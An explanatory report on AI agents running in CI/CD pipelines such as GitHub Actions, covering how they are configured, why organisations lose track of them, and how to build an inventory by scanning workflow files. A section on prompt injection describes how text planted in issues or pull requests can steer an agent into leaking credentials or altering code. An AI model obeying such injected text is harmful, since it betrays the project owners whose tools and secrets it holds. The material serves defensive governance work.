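# AI agents in CI/CD pipelines: how organisations find them, record them and keep them under review

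## How an AI agent comes to run inside a build pipeline

A CI/CD pipeline is a series of automated steps that build, test and release software whenever its code changes or another event occurs in the project. CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery, a practice in which developers merge small changes often and the pipeline checks each one and prepares it for release. For most of their history, pipelines ran only commands that a person had written beforehand, but software teams now also use them to run AI agents. A pipeline agent is a language model that a pipeline runs. It can use tools such as a shell (a program that executes typed commands), a file editor, or commands that change the repository where the project keeps its code. It may sort bug reports, review proposed changes or try to repair a failing test, usually with nobody watching.

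Much of this happens on GitHub Actions, the pipeline service of the code-hosting site GitHub. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a ready-made agent for it. Other hosts, such as GitLab, have their own pipelines that can run the same agents.

### One run, from trigger to last step

Suppose the maintainers of a project want a label on every new issue, an example GitHub uses in its introduction to Actions. An issue is a post in the project's tracker, typically a bug report or a request. The maintainers put a workflow file in the repository's `.github/workflows` folder. This text file defines a pipeline, including the event that starts it (the trigger), the steps that run and their permissions. The trigger can be a new issue, a comment, a schedule, a manual start or a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code that maintainers may accept or refuse.

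When the event occurs, GitHub starts a run made up of one or more jobs. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, which is either a fresh virtual machine supplied by GitHub or a machine the organisation connects itself. The steps of a job normally run in order on the same runner, so a later step can use whatever an earlier one left behind. Each step is either a script or an action, which is a packaged, reusable step that the workflow file calls by name. Many actions come from outside the organisation that uses them.

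A workflow run gets credentials from two sources. GitHub creates the first, a temporary workflow token, at the start of each job, and it determines what the run may change. GitHub limits the token to one repository and cancels it when the job ends, which is after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. The second source is the repository or organisation settings, where someone with administrative rights has stored longer-lasting secrets, such as a key for a model vendor's service or a cloud password. The workflow file refers to these secrets by name.

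These credentials are barely isolated from everything else on the runner. GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of how the company secures its own agents, describes a default in which all components of a run share one trust domain and every process can see the keys stored in environment variables and configuration files. This is convenient for scripts, which do the same thing each time, but it also lets an agent with a shell on that machine read the keys.

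### A workflow file with an agent in it

The file below sets up an agent to label new issues. Its syntax follows *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, Anthropic's guide to running its coding agent, Claude Code, in a pipeline.

```yaml
name: Label new issues
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
jobs:
  label:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
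      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:
          github_token: ${{ github.token }}
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
          prompt: |
            Read issue ${{ github.event.issue.number }} in this repository.
            Add one label to it: bug, enhancement or question.
            Do nothing else.
          claude_args: '--allowedTools "Bash(gh issue view:*),Bash(gh issue edit:*)"'
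```

The `name` line is a title for human readers. The three lines from `on` to `types` make the workflow run when a new issue is opened. `permissions` lets the workflow token read the code (`contents: read`) and change issues (`issues: write`), and denies it any permission not listed. `jobs` contains one job, `label`, and `runs-on` requests a Linux machine from GitHub to run it. The job has two `steps`. `actions/checkout` copies the repository onto that machine, and the next `uses` line calls Anthropic's action, which runs the agent.

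Everything under `with` is a setting for that action. `github_token` passes in the workflow token, so that the agent works within the permissions listed above. Without that line, the action would sign in through Anthropic's GitHub app, whose access to code, issues and pull requests is not set by the `permissions` block, and the file would need one more permission to allow the sign-in. `anthropic_api_key` passes in the stored key to which use of the model is billed. `prompt` holds the task in plain English, and GitHub fills in the issue's number. The last line grants the agent two tools, which are commands for viewing and editing an issue in GitHub's command-line program, `gh`. An agent with a plain-text prompt has no shell and no access to GitHub's interface unless a line like this grants them.

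Software enforces the token's permissions and the tool list, but "Do nothing else" is only an instruction that the model will probably follow, and the `gh issue edit` command can also rewrite an issue's title or text. GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), a tour of agents that GitHub's research group runs for itself, describes a stricter design. The labelling agent has read-only permission for issues, and its declared outputs allow it only to comment and to apply labels from a fixed list of seven.

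Before the agent starts, Anthropic's action checks that whoever opened the issue has write access to the repository, and the run fails if they don't. This check does not appear in the file. A check that limits who can cause an agent to run is called a guard. As written, the example labels only issues that the project's own team opens. A public project that wants to label strangers' issues has to add a setting, `allowed_non_write_users`, that loosens the guard.

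### Scripts, model steps and agents

The same chore needs no AI if every issue can get the same label. A GitHub tutorial uses the same kind of trigger to run a fixed script, a single command that adds the label `triage` to each issue regardless of its wording.

A model step, which only requests text from a language model, falls between a script and an agent. Vercel, a web-hosting company, offers an action that sends a prompt and returns either prose or structured data for later steps to use. The model changes nothing itself, but a later script might use its answer to apply a label, which is why Vercel warns about model output that flows into a script.

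Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, distinguish agentic actions, which can edit files, run commands or post comments, from plain wrappers around a model, which return text. Of the 1,033 actions they classified, 572 were plain wrappers and 160 were agentic. An agent can also be used as a plain model step, as in their worked example from OpenAI's repository for its coding agent, Codex. One job asks Codex to choose labels and return them as data, and a second job runs a script that applies them. Someone listing what runs in a pipeline would do better to classify each step by what it can do than by the task it has been given. They should list model steps as well, because anyone who can influence the model's answer can influence the script that acts on it.

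### Why one file behaves differently on different days

GitHub describes agents as non-deterministic, because they make their decisions during the run, based on what they find in the repository. Two identical issues can get different labels, whereas a fixed script does nearly the same thing every time it is given the same input. The agent's instructions may also lie partly outside the workflow file. Claude Code reads a file called `CLAUDE.md` on every run, if the repository has one, so editing that file changes the agent's instructions without changing the workflow file.

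The model can change as well. The example doesn't name one, so Anthropic uses whatever Claude Code's default model is at the time. A named model stays the same only until the vendor withdraws it. GitHub (2026) set 2 October 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 4.7 in its Copilot assistant, suggested Opus 5 as the replacement, and told customers to update their workflows. A vendor can also shut down the whole service. Workflows could once call GitHub Models, a service for querying language models, by adding the one-line permission `models: read`. GitHub (2026) shut the service down on 30 July 2026, for existing customers too, so a model step that depended on it can no longer get an answer, even if nobody has changed the workflow file.

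The action's code can change too, because the `v1` after its name is a tag that the publisher can point at newer code. Careful teams instead write the identifier of one exact version, which fixes the action's code but not the model behind it. A week of good behaviour from an agent is therefore weak evidence about the next week. The token's permissions, the tool list and the guard are a better basis for judging the agent, since they limit what it can do whichever model is running.

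### Prompt injection and text from strangers

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the labelling example, the body of an issue might contain a sentence meant for the agent rather than the maintainers. If the agent follows it, it does so with the tools and permissions it already has. Older attacks on pipelines needed text that a shell would execute as code, but Wang and colleagues observe that influencing the meaning of what an agent reads is enough. The damage depends on what the agent has access to, and might be a wrong label, a leaked credential or altered code. Attackers have already used prompt injection against real projects.

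Issues and pull requests on a public repository are untrusted input because almost anyone with an account can write them, and an automatic trigger starts the agent before a maintainer has read them. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing such agents on live pipelines, puts the trust boundary between the operator's instructions (the prompt and the workflow file) and everything that arrives from outside, including the code under review. Pull requests are harder to handle than issues because they also bring files, possibly including a new version of the file that an agent reads for standing instructions.

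When a pull request from an outsider's copy of a public repository starts a run, GitHub withholds secrets from that run. But the secrets are available if the workflow's author uses the `pull_request_target` trigger instead, or if an issue starts the run. Microsoft (2026) advises treating any AI workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has access to secrets, file-reading tools or a channel to the outside.

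### Four forms of agent

Agents run in or right beside a pipeline in four forms: a named action, a command-line tool inside a script step, an installed app hosted by a vendor, and a feature of the code platform itself.

**A named action** is the form used in the example, where the workflow file contains a line with the action's published name. Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's action. If the file has no `prompt`, Claude waits until someone writes `@claude` in an issue or a comment, then treats what they wrote as the request.

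**Command-line tool in a script step.** A workflow file can also run an agent from a script step, without calling an agent action. In a sample from GitHub, one script step installs the command-line version of Copilot and the next runs it with a prompt and a flag that suppresses requests for confirmation. The tool signs in with the workflow token, so no vendor key appears in the file either. GitHub warns that this gives the tool broad access to the workflow's environment, and for most purposes it recommends its own Agentic Workflows, in public preview since June 2026. GitHub (2026) explains that the author of an agentic workflow describes the task in a Markdown document, a lightly formatted text file, and a compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow file, so each agent has two files.

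**Installed app.** An administrator installs the vendor's app on a repository or a whole organisation. The agent then runs on the vendor's machines and responds to events in that repository or organisation. Anthropic's Code Review works this way and needs no workflow file to review pull requests. The administrator has to accept the app's permissions as a set. The Claude app's permissions include write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files, because the same app serves several Claude products, including the named action. Someone who finds the app in the settings therefore can't tell from that alone which of those products the team uses.

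GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, is built into the platform. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it runs in a temporary environment powered by GitHub Actions for up to 59 minutes a session, and people start it by assigning it an issue or mentioning `@copilot` on a pull request. Since June 2026, it can also start without a person. GitHub's *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) introduced automations, which users set up by writing a prompt and choosing a trigger, tools and a model. An automation can, for example, label new issues. In August, GitHub (2026) added comments as a trigger.

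By default, an automation ignores events from people without write access, much as Anthropic's action does. It is harder to find than a workflow file. GitHub's *About Copilot automations* explains that anyone with write access to a repository can create an automation, that GitHub stores it outside the repository's contents, so it is never reviewed in a pull request, and that only its creator can see it. Repository administrators can see only the sessions it starts, once it has run.

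## Why organisations lose count of their pipeline agents

Organisations usually check new software at a few fixed points, such as when someone buys it, asks for a password or installs it on a company machine. A pipeline agent can start work without going through any of these checks, because the team that wants it often already has an account with the code host, a key for a model and permission to change its own repositories. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure software, observes that unapproved AI often starts with a well-meaning engineer who wants to work faster, and rarely with a malicious insider.

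### Routes into the pipeline

The simplest way to add an agent to a pipeline is to edit a workflow file. A developer makes the edit, a colleague approves the pull request, and the agent runs at the next trigger. The change can be tiny. In the labelling example, it is one `uses` line and its settings. According to tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, reviewers know how to catch bugs, security holes and bad style, but nobody has trained them to see that three new lines can raise a governance issue. The change often needs no new credential, because an administrator may have already stored one model key for the whole organisation, and Copilot's command-line tool signs in with the workflow token.

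Many teams start a new repository by copying an old one or a template, including its workflow folder and the prompts and permissions in it, however old. One team's decision to use an agent can therefore put agents in forty repositories, 39 of which nobody considered. *GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) traced workflow files through the histories of public repositories and found that agents disappeared in batches. On one day in September 2026, 32 repositories of packages for the R programming language stopped using their agents. Since these agents were removed together, their workflow files were probably added together too.

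Installing an app doesn't require a change to any file. On GitHub, a repository's administrator, who is often a senior developer on the team, can usually install a vendor's app on the repository without asking the organisation's owners. If an owner installs an app for all repositories, it also covers those that the organisation creates later. A team that only wanted review comments may end up with an app that can change the repository's code.

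Sometimes the agent comes with a product that the organisation approved long ago. A company that approved Copilot before June 2026 approved a coding agent that a person had to start, and may never have decided whether to allow the automations that GitHub has since added. BankInfoSecurity's *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (2026), an interview with a consultant, also mentions agent features that are on by default.

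Repositories also change owners. A company that buys another gets its workflow files along with its code, and when a repository moves to a new owner on GitHub, the secrets stored in it move too. An agent can therefore keep running on its old key in an organisation that does not know about it. Forking, which makes a linked copy of someone else's repository, carries less risk because the copy includes the workflow files but not the secrets, and GitHub keeps the workflows switched off until someone enables them. That person probably wants to run the tests and may not notice that they are also enabling an agent.

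Agents can also create more agents. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, study company laptops, where agents leave behind unapproved scripts and automations, some of which also call a model. They model the monthly growth factor of this stock as g = 1 − δ + σφ, where δ is the share of the stock that the organisation retires each month, φ is the share that consists of agents, and σ is the number of new items each of those agents creates in a month. If σφ is 0.10 and the organisation retires 5% a month, g is 1.05, and the stock grows by 5% a month even if employees add nothing. If it retires 15% instead, g falls to 0.95 and the stock levels off. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so there is no evidence that a real company meets the condition for runaway growth (g > 1). Something similar could happen in a pipeline, since the Claude app's permissions include write access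 to workflow files, but where a repository requires review, a person would still have to approve the new file.

### What the existing records contain

A dependency list names the packages that go into a product. An agent that reviews pull requests isn't part of the product, so it isn't listed. GitHub's dependency graph also includes the actions that workflow files call, but an agent appears there as one action among many and isn't marked as an agent. An agent that runs as a command in a script step doesn't appear. Ogenrwot and colleagues found this form in 27.6% of the workflows in which they first detected an agent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7.3% in the second quarter of 2025. File names rarely help, because a workflow that runs an agent can have the same name as any other.

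Code scanners search for flaws, so they don't report an agent whose action has no known vulnerability and whose settings break no rule. Scanners for leaked secrets miss it too if the workflow file is properly written, because the file then contains only the secret's name.

In an account review, a manager goes through a list of accounts and confirms that each holder still needs access. A pipeline agent often has no account of its own. It uses the workflow token, which lasts no longer than the job, so there may be no credential to review. The agent's past actions are also hard to identify, because GitHub attributes all actions taken with the workflow token to a shared account, `github-actions[bot]`, whether an agent or a fixed script did the work. BankInfoSecurity notes the same difficulty with API keys that several agents share. CNCF recommends giving every agent its own identity and a named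 human owner. An installed app has its own identity, which makes it easier to find on a list.

Network monitoring caught many unapproved tools in the past because they connected to services that the company didn't recognise. According to tianpan.co, an agent inside an approved system gives no such signal because its calls look like the system's normal traffic. If the agent runs on one of GitHub's machines, its traffic usually doesn't cross the company's network at all. Monitoring laptops doesn't help with these agents either. Canale and Soulis excluded agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud from their study because they leave no trace on the laptop.

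### What counts as a shadow agent

The term "shadow AI" comes from shadow IT, an older term for technology that employees use without the IT department's approval. CNCF's definition of shadow AI covers any AI tool, model, agent, extension or integration that people use to make software without formal approval, ownership, risk assessment or monitoring. This can include a chatbot that a developer pastes an error message into.

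In *Shadow Agents, Standing Privileges, and the Governance Gap Between Deployment and Discovery*, an O'Reilly article, Badlani and Bansal (2026) write of agents that "nobody sanctioned" and "nobody tracked". They treat these as a separate problem from approved agents that have too much access, but do not formally define shadow agents.

O'Reilly's term is narrower because it applies only to agents, and it depends on fewer conditions. Under CNCF's wording, an agent seems to count as shadow AI if it lacks any one of the four things. An agent that the security team approved last year would therefore become shadow AI if its only owner has since left. Badlani and Bansal would treat the same agent as approved but in need of review.

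The two texts also differ over the merged workflow file. A colleague approved the pull request, so the agent had some approval, and the repository's history records who added it and when. But a colleague's approval falls short of the formal approval that CNCF has in mind. A third definition comes from *How to Discover Shadow AI Agents in Your Enterprise*, an article by kenhuangus sponsored by TraceForce, a company that sells agent discovery. It covers only autonomous processes that can call tools, which excludes model steps, but it includes every such process that has not been inventoried, reviewed and approved through a formal process.

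An agent in a pipeline is a shadow agent if the people responsible for security do not know about it or have not approved it. A reviewer's approval of a pull request counts only if the organisation has given that reviewer the authority to approve agents. Some shadow agents still have to be found, while others are known but need a decision. Publications often report a count of one kind as a count of the other.

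### One company with 18,000 agents

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that a Fortune 500 customer of CrowdStrike, a security company, turned on agent discovery in August 2026 and found 18,000 AI agents active on its endpoints (laptops and other devices). The customer had approved 300. CrowdStrike's president opened a keynote with the figure, then introduced Falcon Guardian. *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes the product as software that finds a company's agents and shuts down those its security team has not approved.

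CrowdStrike chose this customer to help sell a product, so the gap between agents and approvals may be unusually large. It is also unclear whether the 18,000 agents and the 300 approvals were counted in the same way. The 18,000 included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro, coding tools that developers install on their own machines. If every copy counts as an agent, 6,000 developers with three tools each would account for the whole number, and a few purchasing decisions could have approved them all. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the other 17,700 were shadow AI.

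CrowdStrike also estimates that there are roughly 90 agents per employee, based on outside research that it did not identify. At that rate, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, far fewer than a Fortune 500 company normally has, so the two figures probably measure different things.

The ratio of 60 agents found to one approved also can't serve as an estimate for pipelines, because the count covers the wrong machines. Security software on a company's laptops can't detect an agent on a new virtual machine that GitHub provides and then discards. Such software might detect one on a runner that the company operates, if it is installed there. Still, the case suggests that a large company's list of approved agents can fall far short of what a search finds, even on machines that carry the company's own security software.

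### What the surveys asked

Surveys at least cover more than one company. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, published two in April 2026. In each case, a company that sells security for AI agents paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 82% of survey respondents had discovered at least one "AI agent or workflow" in the past year that security or IT had not known about. For 41%, this had happened more than once. Token Security sponsored the survey, which ran online in January 2026 and drew 418 responses from IT and security professionals. The alliance words the main finding less carefully in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), which draws on the same survey.

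The headline is stronger than that finding. Respondents could report only agents that someone had discovered, so the survey could not count those still unknown. An organisation that searches hard is also more likely to answer yes than one that has never looked, so a "no" may mean only that nobody checked. The words "or workflow" may also have brought in automations that some respondents would not call agents.

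In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence in how well they could see their agents. If every respondent answered both questions, at least half must have both reported high confidence and found an agent they hadn't known about. The alliance plausibly takes this as a sign of misplaced confidence, but some of these respondents may have become confident because they had just searched for agents and dealt with what they found.

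The Cloud Security Alliance ran the other survey in September and November 2025, with sponsorship from Zenity, and received 445 responses. In the resulting report, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 54% of organisations reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. This figure concerns approval, since respondents must know about at least some of these agents to count them. The other 46% may have had none, had more than 100, or not known. A lack of defined owners may help explain why a known agent can go without a decision on approval. Only 15% of respondents said that at least 76% of their agents had a defined owner.

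Badlani and Bansal also cite figures from other reports. Saviynt, which sells identity-management software, found that 75% of chief information security officers had discovered unsanctioned AI tools in production. Verizon found that 45% of the workforce used AI tools their employer had not approved. The O'Reilly article does not describe the sample or give the question wording for either figure, and both figures cover AI tools, which are not necessarily agents.

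The alliance describes its respondents only as professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations, so its percentages may not hold for companies in general. Its surveys are still reasonable evidence that many security staff have found an unexpected agent. They contain no estimate of how many agents a typical company has missed.

### Unknown agents in pipelines

No public study appears to count unknown agents in pipelines specifically. The Token-sponsored survey comes closest, because respondents reported where unexpected agents had turned up. Internal automation or scripting was chosen by 51% and developer-created workflows by 40%, and respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. Either category could include pipeline agents, but both also cover automation outside pipelines, such as a script that runs every night on an office server.

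Ogenrwot and colleagues found agents in the CI/CD workflow histories of 6,345 of about 196,000 public repositories. They did not ask the owners whether they knew about these agents, and the owners may have known about all of them. The study also did not cover private repositories, where companies keep most of their own code.

Its figures still give some indication of how quickly a list of agents goes out of date. An estimated 20% of the repositories that adopted an agent had none three months later, and 44% had none after a year. Some of these may only have moved the agent into a shared workflow in another repository, where the researchers' tool could not follow it. A company could lose track of an agent in the same way. Agents were also about three times as common in repositories less than a year old (7.9%) as in older ones (2.6%). If companies' private code follows the same pattern, agents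 are most common in the repositories that an annual review is least likely to have covered.

An organisation can roughly estimate how many agents it has by comparing two searches that work in different ways, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. Suppose a scan of workflow files finds 40 agents and the bills from model vendors point to 30, with 20 agents on both lists. The scan found 20 of the 30 billed agents, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all agents, there are about 60, and ten of them are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss certain kinds of agent, such as a Copilot automation that has no workflow file and runs on a subscription the company already pays for.

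## Building the inventory by scanning workflow files

A static scan finds agents by reading configuration files, without running anything. It works for named actions and command-line agents because the pipeline can start them only if some file contains the action's name or the command. The hard parts are reading every relevant file and recognising more than the few best-known names.

### The procedure

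The scan starts from a complete list of the organisation's repositories and ends with one record per agent. In outline:

```
for each repository on the organisation's list:
    for each branch in scope:
        fetch every .yml and .yaml file in .github/workflows
        if that fails, log the branch as "not scanned"
        for each file: SCAN(file, caller = file)

SCAN(file, caller):
    parse the file into jobs and steps
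    if it is a compiled agentic workflow:
        write one record and return
    for each job that calls another workflow:
        SCAN(that workflow, caller)
    for each step that calls an action:
        name = the part before "@"
        if name is on the list of AI actions, write a record
        else if the action is itself a list of steps, SCAN(its file, caller)
        else if name is not on the list of non-AI actions, log it for checking
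    for each script step:
        if a command starts a known agent, write a record
        if a command runs another script, search that script as well
    log every file that does not open as "unresolved"
```

The `caller` is the workflow file at the start of the chain. If 12 repositories call one shared workflow that contains an agent, the scan writes 12 records that point to the same definition. The records are separate because the 12 agents can differ in what they are allowed to do. According to GitHub's *Reusable workflows*, a shared workflow runs in the context of the workflow that called it, and it can reduce the token permissions it receives but not raise them.

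The security company Trail of Bits documents much of this procedure in its *Agentic Actions Auditor*, a "skill", or set of written instructions, that a user installs in Claude Code. Claude then reads a repository's workflow files and lists the AI steps, which is the only part relevant to an inventory, and looks for ways an outsider could influence those steps.

Because a language model carries out the instructions, two audits of the same repository could differ, and a workflow file might contain text aimed at the auditor. Trail of Bits tells Claude to treat every fetched file as data and never to run any of it. The auditor works only with GitHub and checks one repository at a time. An organisation with hundreds of repositories would probably do better to put the same steps into an ordinary script, which always gives the same result for the same files.

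### Which repositories and branches to read

Typing an action's name into GitHub's search box is the quickest way to look for agents, but it doesn't produce an inventory. The website search shows at most 100 results and leaves out generated code, which may include compiled agentic workflows. GitHub also warns that the search doesn't index all code or support exhaustive searches. A separate interface for programs returns up to 1,000 results per query from at most 4,000 repositories, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search*. It omits repositories that the account running the query can't access, without returning an error message.

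A safer method is to list the repositories first, fetch each one's workflow folder, and compare the number scanned with the number listed. For each repository, the auditor requests the names of the files in `.github/workflows`, keeps those ending in `.yml` or `.yaml`, and requests their contents. It ignores copies of workflow files elsewhere in the repository, such as those in test data. To scan a branch other than the default one (usually `main`), the user names it once, and the auditor must include that name in every request, because requests without it return the default branch's version.

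The results need to list failed requests separately from repositories that have no workflow files. When GitHub returns a "not found" error, the auditor reports that the repository either doesn't exist or is private, so its contents are unknown. When a repository has no workflow files, the auditor reports zero workflows. Ogenrwot and colleagues could not read 681 repositories, mostly because the owners had deleted them or made them private, but kept them in the dataset with their status.

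Which branches to scan depends on what triggers the workflows. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* states that new issues, comments on issues and discussions start a workflow only if its file is on the default branch. A scan of default branches therefore covers every workflow that a stranger can start by posting an issue or a comment. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that many other events use the version of the file from the event's commit or branch, so a push to an old release branch can still start an agent that the team removed from `main` a year ago.

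The `pull_request` trigger is harder to cover because it uses the workflow files as they would be after the merge. A pull request can therefore add a workflow that runs before the merge, and a scan of permanent branches won't find it. A first inventory could reasonably cover the default branch of every repository and any release branches that still receive changes. It should list the branches scanned so that readers don't assume it covers every branch.

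Having many repositories need not prevent a full scan. Ogenrwot and colleagues copied almost 197,000 in three days. They first skipped files above 64 kilobytes to save space, then fetched the larger workflow files separately so that every history would be complete. A company that sets a size limit needs the same second pass, because a compiled agentic workflow can exceed 64 kilobytes.

### Recognising an agent in a file

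The scan should parse each file into jobs and steps before it looks for agent names. A plain text search matches commented-out lines, which don't run. It can also miss agents, because workflow files allow aliases, which are references that repeat a block defined elsewhere in the file. If a second job is an alias of the first, the agent's name appears once but two jobs run it. When a file won't parse, the scan can fall back on a text search and mark the result as doubtful.

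For steps that call an action, the auditor compares the part of the name before the `@` with five known names:

- `anthropics/claude-code-action`, which runs Claude Code
- `openai/codex-action`, which runs Codex
- `google-github-actions/run-gemini-cli`, which runs Google's Gemini CLI
- `google-gemini/gemini-cli-action`, an older action for Gemini CLI that Google has archived
- `actions/ai-inference`, GitHub's action for sending a prompt to a model

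The scan leaves the version, which is the part after the `@`, out of the comparison because including it would require a new entry for every release. The record should still include the version, because it determines which code runs.

The first four actions run agents, while `actions/ai-inference` is normally a model step. Some of these steps no longer work because they relied on the discontinued GitHub Models service. The broken steps still belong in the inventory until someone deletes them, partly because a developer may repair one by giving it a key for another service.

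The five names leave out some widely used actions. Anthropic also publishes `anthropics/claude-code-base-action`, which Wang and colleagues found in 227 workflows. They found `grll/claude-code-action`, which comes from another publisher but has the same short name as Anthropic's main action, in 125. A scan can catch actions like this one by also comparing the short name without the owner, though this produces a few more matches to check by hand.

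The auditor's name list contains no commands, so a scan that relies on it misses agents that start from a script step. Ogenrwot and colleagues wrote a tool, cai-miner, that also searches script steps for commands such as `claude -p` and `codex exec`, and for the names of the packages that install these programs. It recognises compiled agentic workflows by their header, which names the agent they run. It also looks for `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, a file name that GitHub reserves for preparing the machine on which Copilot cloud agent works. That file doesn't start the agent, but it suggests that someone on the project uses Copilot or intended to.

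Two of the researchers then read a sample of 576 matches by hand, without seeing how the tool had classified them:

| What the tool matched | Matches read | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Header of a compiled agentic workflow | 80 | 98.8% |
| Name of a known agent's action | 128 | 96.1% |
| Copilot's reserved setup file | 30 | 86.7% |
| Agent command in a script step | 116 | 81.9% |
| Other action from GitHub's AI category | 96 | 51.0% |
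| Text match in a file that didn't parse | 30 | 46.7% |
| Only a model key or a model service's address | 96 | 42.7% |

For the setup file, "confirmed" means the file contained valid Copilot settings. The false matches among commands included steps that installed an agent or mentioned its name without running it. A scan can write records for the first two rows automatically, but someone should check the rest.

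The files in the last row are worth reading by hand. A file that refers to `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` may only be testing a product the company has built on Claude, so cai-miner doesn't count the key's name as proof of an agent. But 41 of the 96 files did contain an agent. A company with 50 such files can read them all in an afternoon and might find about 20 agents that its other rules missed.

To find agents that the tool had missed, the researchers also checked a sample of 200 workflow files that it had not flagged but that contained broad keywords such as "agent" or "llm". Eleven of them (5.5%) ran an agent. This doesn't give the tool's overall miss rate, because the sample excluded any agents in files without those keywords.

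### An agent hidden one file away

Suppose a company called Acme has a repository, `acme/shop`, with a single workflow file, `pr.yml`:

```yaml
name: Pull request checks
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
  pull-requests: write
jobs:
  checks:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - run: npm test
      - uses: ./.github/actions/summarise
        with:
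          key: ${{ secrets.SUMMARY_KEY }}
```

Nothing here mentions a model, and even the key has a neutral name. The last step calls a composite action, which is a bundle of steps that a workflow runs as if it were one step. The `./` at the start means that the action is in the same repository, where its folder contains a file called `action.yml`:

```yaml
name: Summarise changes
description: Posts a summary of a pull request
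inputs:
  key:
    description: Key for the summary service
    required: true
runs:
  using: composite
  steps:
    - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
      with:
        anthropic_api_key: ${{ inputs.key }}
        github_token: ${{ github.token }}
        prompt: |
          Summarise pull request ${{ github.event.pull_request.number }}
          in one comment.
        claude_args: '--allowedTools "Bash(gh pr diff:*),Bash(gh pr comment:*)"'
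```

The scan fetches `pr.yml` but not `action.yml`, which is outside the workflows folder. Parsing produces one job with three steps. The first calls `actions/checkout`, which is on the list of non-AI actions. The second, `npm test`, matches no agent command, but it runs whatever the project's `package.json` file defines as its test. The scan reads that entry and finds an ordinary test program. The third step's name is on neither list, so the scan opens `action.yml`, sees that the action is a list of steps, and compares each of them with the known names. It takes `@v1` off the only one, finds a match, and writes this record:

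| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Repository and branch | `acme/shop`, `main` |
| Calling workflow | `.github/workflows/pr.yml` |
| Job and step | `checks`, third step |
| Defined in | `.github/actions/summarise/action.yml`, first step |
| Action and version | `anthropics/claude-code-action@v1` |
| Type | Agent, named action |
| Files followed | 1 |

Trail of Bits records similar details for each match: the workflow file, the job, the step's name or identifier, the full reference with its version, and the type of action. The "Defined in" field is added here because it helps when several workflows share one definition. The finished inventory should also include the trigger, the permissions and the tool list, which the scan can collect after it finds the agent.

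The auditor can find this agent because it follows calls one level deep. It opens composite actions in the same repository, and reusable workflows (whole workflows that a job calls) in the same repository or another one. It logs any further calls inside those files as unresolved.

Suppose that Acme's platform team moves the `checks` job and the composite action into another repository, `acme/ci`, with the job in a shared workflow. Each product repository then needs only one line to call it. The agent is now two files away from `pr.yml`, but the auditor stops at the shared workflow after noting that it calls something else. Chains can be much longer than this, because in November 2025 GitHub raised the limit on nested workflows from four levels to ten, and the number of workflows that one run can call from 20 to 50 (GitHub, 2025). An organisation's own script can follow calls until none remain.

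The order of the auditor's instructions is also a problem. They tell Claude to stop if no workflow file contains a known AI action, and only afterwards describe the search through other files. If Claude follows them strictly in order, it will report that `acme/shop` has no AI steps, because the only agent is in `action.yml`. Anyone who uses the auditor to build an inventory should change the instructions so that Claude follows the calls before deciding whether to stop.

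Some chains end in a file that the scan can open but can't interpret. An action may be a JavaScript program rather than a list of steps, and the program may start an agent without using any name the scan searches for. Someone then has to read the action's documentation and add the action to the list of AI actions or the list of non-AI ones. Each decision covers every workflow in the organisation that uses the action, so the amount of checking falls quickly after the first scan.

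Some teams share agents across repositories. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, studied 365 GitHub projects that had compiled agentic workflows and at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). In 108 of them (29.6%), at least one workflow came from a Markdown source in another repository. A scan still finds these agents because the compiled file is in the project itself, but the instructions people wrote for the agent are in the other repository. Those instructions can be long, as the median Markdown file had about 557 words of text below its settings. The compiled file may contain a comment with the source's repository, path and version, which the scan can copy into the record.

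### How much a short list of names covers

The corpus that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026 shows which AI actions people use, so it can serve as a rough test of a short list of actions. They built it to look for workflows that outsiders could manipulate, and confirmed 496.

They began with GitHub's Marketplace, a catalogue of published actions, and took all 1,027 entries in its "AI-assisted" category. Keyword searches added eight more, including OpenAI's Codex action, bringing the total to 1,035 candidates. They then searched GitHub, excluding forks, for workflow files with a `uses:` line containing each candidate's name. Because a search returns at most 1,000 results, they split large searches by file size. If a query has 2,600 matches, for example, a researcher can first search files up to 2,000 bytes, then those between 2,001 and 4,000 bytes, and so on, dividing any range that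 still has more than 1,000 matches. Khelifi and colleagues used the same technique.

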